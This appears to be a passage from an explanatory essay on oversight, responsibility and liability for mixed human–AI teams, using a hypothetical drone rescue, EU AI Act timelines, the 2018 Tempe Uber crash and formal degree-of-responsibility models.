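| Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU | 20 January 2027 | Work safely with a machine and understand its planned actions |
| Article 14 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act | 2 December 2027 | Understand, override and stop the system |
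| Article 14 | AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 | The same |
| EASA, Level 2 | Machine learning in aviation | Guidance since March 2024; rules proposed | Oversee and override the system at any time |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the last two starting dates for Article 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, regardless of when the standards appear.

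The Omnibus also changed which law applies to robots. Article 14 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot sold in 2027 will therefore come under the Machinery Regulation, possibly before the regulation contains the new requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. EU law is worded more loosely for aviation, where new rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's requirements "into account".

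Different laws could cover different members of one team. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities. If the coordinating program decided which rescue boat to send first, it would probably be high-risk, and Article 14 would apply to it directly. The drones would come under aviation rules or, as search and rescue aircraft, under national rules. If the service already used the program before December 2027, the Omnibus would normally give it until 2 August 2030 to comply, the final deadline for systems used by public authorities. A significant change to the program's design would make the duties apply sooner.

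Legal 500 reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as a reason to classify them as less risky, so the program stays in the high-risk category even with a person in the team. Article 14 is written for people overseeing a single system, but the commander oversees several that influence one another. A stop button on each drone and another on the program may satisfy the article for each product separately. But if the commander stops only the program, the drones still need a safe default, and somebody has to check that it works for all three at once.

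### Separate updates and different suppliers

Suppose the drones come from one company, the boat radios from another, the coordinating program from a third, and the operator's display from a fourth. If three versions of each product are in use, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations. Each supplier may have tested its latest version with only one version of each of the other products.

The drone company now releases an update that sends "ready" two seconds before the drone reaches its target, to give the operator more time to decide. The company's assurance case still holds, and the release rule hasn't changed. But the coordinating program treats "ready" as meaning that the drone has arrived, so it sends the next drone through airspace the first may still occupy. The program's assurance case relied on the old meaning of the message, so it no longer holds, even though the program's supplier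 has changed nothing.

Existing schemes deal with parts of this problem. EASA covers only models frozen at approval, and its 2026 conference paper warns that systems may be sensitive to model updates and that supply chains often cross borders. The AI Act is concerned with significant changes to a system's design, and the drone company could reasonably say it has made none. The Omnibus also strengthened the duties between companies. According to Legal 500, Article 25 now requires written agreements with suppliers of AI models, tools and components, and specifies what information and technical access a system's original provider must give a company that takes over its role. Such agreements could oblige the drone company to announce the new timing, but only if someone realised beforehand that the timing mattered.

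The rescue service could keep its own assurance case for the whole team and have the program compare version numbers with a list of tested combinations before take-off. This check would have caught the update. But the approach requires evidence that suppliers may regard as confidential, and new tests whenever a supplier releases a new version. A supplier of a language model may even change the model behind an online service without changing the name the program uses for it.

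A strict list also fails when the team most needs help. For example, a neighbouring fire service may bring a fourth drone to a water rescue the day after the manufacturer updated it. Each machine has its own approval, but nobody has tested them together. The commander can leave the drone on the ground or fly it outside the conditions covered by the team's assurance case. No scheme yet specifies who must approve the new combination, or how much evidence that person needs during a rescue.

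## Who is responsible when a mixed team causes harm

Suppose the commander flies the neighbouring service's drone even though nobody has tested it with the team. Drone 1 and the borrowed drone both report that an island is clear, the coordinating program closes the area, and the boats move on. In the morning, a crew finds one of the campers dead on the island, wrapped in a foil blanket, which hides body heat from a thermal camera. Drone 1's manual includes a warning about this, but nobody on the team had read that page. The operator could have checked the images, but she had twelve others to check.

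### Four meanings of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four senses of the word, based on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

| Sense | Meaning | On the river |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Helped to bring the harm about | Both drones, the program, the commander, and the flood |
| Role | Had a task or a duty | The drones had to search; the operator had to check doubtful images |
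| Moral | Has to justify what they did, and may deserve blame | The commander, if he could have foreseen the error and acted differently |
| Legal liability | May have to pay or face punishment | Perhaps the rescue service or a manufacturer |

Something can be a cause without being the main cause. Porter and colleagues suggest counting any necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, so even the foil blanket is a cause of the death. To be morally responsible, a person must also have been able to act differently and to foresee what could happen. She deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

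In this framework, a drone can be responsible only in the sense that it caused something or had a task. It can't have duties, deserve blame or be liable, because AI systems are not legal persons anywhere and, as Porter and colleagues argue, they can't choose to act differently. Moral and legal responsibility therefore have to lie with people or organisations, including some that may not have caused the harm. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold one party responsible for another's act, as it often does with employers.

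### The responsibility gap

Sometimes there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines make such cases more common:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She has to know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator has it while the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
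3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on. The manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do, so no manual can tell the operator.
4. Supervision can't always restore control, because the machine may be too fast, may have information that people lack, or may work where no expert is available.
5. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control, and holding anybody responsible would be unjust.

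One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and then runs into a child. He thinks society needs learning machines too much to give them up, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap through morality and law.

The third premise is the most doubtful. The dog's manufacturer couldn't predict the gallop but could have limited the dog's speed indoors. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without adequate warnings. He is right that statistics don't guarantee what one machine will do, but people often take responsibility for risks they know only statistically, as drug companies do with side effects. Many current systems also don't learn during use. The drones' vision software may be fixed at approval and still make errors nobody predicted, so any responsibility gap doesn't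 depend on learning.

Other philosophers accept that some harms have no culprit but deny that this is a moral problem. Simpson and Müller, as described in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), argue that bridges sometimes collapse although everybody took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. They argue that society could accept the same of AI if developers made the risks as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge but not yet for AI. Their objection is even stronger for mixed teams, since no scheme specifies how much testing a new combination of members needs.

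Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that there are at least four gaps:

- Culpability: everybody involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame.
- Moral accountability: people can't explain their own actions to one another. The operator can't tell the camper's family why the drones reported the island as clear.
- Public accountability: a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens, perhaps because a supplier keeps its software secret.
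- Active responsibility: people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Matthias was concerned with culpability, but closing one responsibility gap may leave others open. For example, a family may receive compensation for a death without an explanation of why it happened, and explaining it to them doesn't prevent another death. These gaps are older than AI, since large bureaucracies have long produced harms to which many people each contributed a little.

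Assigning duties in advance mainly addresses active responsibility. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) go further, proposing that the people involved with opaque medical systems voluntarily accept some responsibility for errors even if they aren't strictly to blame. A drone supplier could likewise promise to investigate and pay whenever a drone misses someone. But an organisation can assign a duty to someone badly placed to fulfil it, which is part of what happened in Tempe.

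### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo driven by Uber's automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber was testing the system on public roads, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to supervise it and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

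| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looks down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looks down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
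| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

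Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely, not if it would only reduce the impact. At 1.2 seconds, the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced its speed to

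> √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second

or about 18 mph (ignoring the time the brakes need to take effect). Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

Vasquez was streaming a television show. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

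The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber's unit had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly, and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The company recorded its drivers on video but rarely reviewed their behaviour. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the crash it had cut each car's crew from two people to one, and the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

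None of this settles who was legally at fault. The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year and that she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). KTNV reported that the offence would become a misdemeanour if she met the conditions of her probation.

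### Did the driver absorb the blame?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had limited control over the failure. The title refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the human protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve had stuck open and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank. The operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, although the managers had ignored recurring problems and the control room was badly designed.

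The Tempe case partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez was the only person convicted. Uber relied on her as the last safeguard, but its system didn't alert her when it suppressed braking, and people who only watch a machine often react late. Porter and colleagues cite the case as an example of a "liability sink", the legal counterpart of Elish's idea, although they also say that Vasquez was certainly negligent.

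However, Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them. She probably only had to watch the road. The investigators also described the company's failings at length, so the official explanation did not protect Uber. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than Elish's: criminal punishment fell on the nearest human, while the organisation's failures led to no conviction. Her negligence does not cancel the company's, but prosecutors may find it easier to connect a phone to one driver than a poor safety culture to one manager.

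Juries in civil cases can divide the blame. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash that happened while its Autopilot system was on. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a concept, so they can't show how often the nearest human takes all the blame.

### Calculating a degree of responsibility

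Jurors divide responsibility by judgement, but Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a formula for the causal part of it:

> degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before this member's act becomes decisive. If the act isn't a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the result is 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has degree 1.

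The same calculation applies to the two drones that wrongly reported the island as clear. If the program needs both reports to close the island, changing either one alone would have kept it open, so *k* = 0 and each report has degree 1. If either report is enough, changing one would have kept the island open only if the other had changed too, so *k* = 1 and each has degree 1/2.

Two members can each have degree 1, so these numbers are not shares of the blame. They also don't measure how good the design is, since requiring two reports is the safer rule but gives each wrong report a higher degree.

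In Tempe, the collision probably depended on the driver's inattention. It also depended on the software, if Uber was right in telling the NTSB that a revised version would have braked in time. Fortune reports that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The collision also depended on Herzberg crossing there, so all three have degree 1. Blaming the driver's inattention therefore doesn't exclude blaming the software, but the formula can't rank the two.

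The degree of responsibility also leaves out what people knew. Chockler and Halpern add a "degree of blame", which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered, or should have considered, possible. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

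The degree still doesn't account for duty or ability. A tourist who saw the camper on the island and told nobody could have the same degree as the operator whose job was to check the images. An operator with twelve images waiting could have the same degree as one with nothing else to do. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal. This might separate the tourist from the operator, because it is not normal to neglect one's job.

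*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019), by Vahid Yazdanpanah and colleagues, instead starts from ability, analysing the responsibility of groups through the strategies available to their members and what the members know. Suppose a swimmer is either behind the island or under the bridge, and drone 3 has enough battery to search only one place. One of its options would save her, but it can't tell which. Drone 1 has seen her but is too far away to help. If the drones can exchange messages, the pair is responsible for failing to save her, because they could have done it together although neither could have done it alone.

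*Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (2021) adds duty as a condition. A team is accountable for an unfinished task only if it was allocated the task and was able to fulfil it. The method then gives each member a degree of accountability. Engineers can use a machine's degree to decide what to repair, but it doesn't mean the machine is to blame. The method needs a formal model of what every member could have done, which is hard to write when one of the members is a tired operator.

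### Named duties and useful logs

*What's my role?* identifies three ways role responsibility can fail: a duty may be unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. On the river, for example, nobody was assigned to read the manual's warning about foil blankets. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and compatible with the person's other duties. The instruction "check every image", for example, is clear but may not be achievable at one in the morning.

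The river team could write its duties like this:

- The manufacturer tells the service when its camera is likely to miss people.
- The service's safety officer makes sure that the operator and the commander know these limits.
- The commander approves the rule for closing an area.
- The operator checks doubtful images. If more than five are waiting, the commander assigns a second person or keeps the areas open.

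A log should then connect every action to a member and an authorisation. For the island, it might contain these entries:

| Time | Member | Action | Authorised by | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:40:00 | Commander | Sets a rule that two reports close an area | His role | Search plan 3 |
| 01:12:05 | Drone 1, software 5.2 | Reports the island clear | Search order 17 | 212 thermal images |
| 01:14:31 | Borrowed drone, software unknown | Reports the island clear | Search order 18 | 140 thermal images |
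| 01:14:32 | Coordinating program | Closes the island | Commander's rule of 18:40 | Both reports |

An investigator can see that both drones relied on heat alone, so the second report was a weak check on the first. She can also see that the program followed the commander's rule and that nobody recorded the borrowed drone's software version. For an LLM agent, the log should contain the tool call and the permission that allowed it, not just the agent's explanation.

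A handover needs two entries, one when a member offers a decision and one when another accepts it. Until the second entry is made, the decision stays with the member who offered it. If that member can't act either, a default applies, such as keeping the area open.

In the Tempe case, a slight communication delay meant the NTSB could not tell whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before Vasquez took the wheel. A camera recorded where Vasquez was looking, but a car's log wouldn't show why the company had removed the second operator. If an organisation records its front-line staff in detail and its managers hardly at all, the evidence will implicate the front-line staff. The log should therefore include decisions about staffing, software and alarm settings, as well as what the operator could see and how many other requests were waiting.

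### Liability law in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. If the camper had survived with injuries, she could claim compensation from a drone's manufacturer without proving negligence, but she would have to prove that the drone was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm.

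Several provisions suit mixed teams. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. The court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.

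The manufacturer of drone 1 would probably point to the warning in its manual. A manufacturer can also escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The commander's decision to fly an untested combination of drones falls under national law, not the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

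Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company will answer for how an authorised self-driving car drives itself, and the person in the driver's seat will generally not face prosecution for it. The government plans to bring the Act's main provisions into force in 2027. This protection wouldn't cover a test driver like Vasquez, whose car still needed supervision. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

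Two rulings from 2024 treated a company as potentially liable for what its software did. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In California, a federal judge let a discrimination case against the software company Workday go ahead on the theory that the company, rather than its software, had acted as an agent of the employers whose applicants it screened. The judge didn't decide whether any discrimination had taken place. Neither case involved several AI agents working together, so the rulings offer little guidance on how courts would divide liability within such a team.

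### Harm that nobody could foresee

Suppose the drone supplier releases an update that makes a hovering drone back away when a boat comes within 50 metres, to protect the crew from the rotors. The boat crews have learned to steer towards hovering drones, because the drones hover where they find people. The supplier doesn't know about this habit, and the crews don't know about the update. One night, a crew follows a retreating drone downstream and over a weir.

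The boat would have stayed safe if either the update or the habit had been absent, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. But if neither the supplier nor the crew had any reason to consider the combination, both have a degree of blame of 0. Insurance or a public fund could compensate the crew, as already happens after many accidents that are nobody's fault. But compensation wouldn't give anyone a reason to look for other dangerous combinations.

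The rescue service is best placed to look for dangerous combinations, because it deals with both the supplier and the crews. However, it should not have a duty to find every one, because duties should be achievable and the service can only search for some of them. After an accident, the combination it missed will seem obvious. There is no accepted standard for how much searching is enough, so a court or an inquiry cannot reliably judge whether the service was careless or unlucky.
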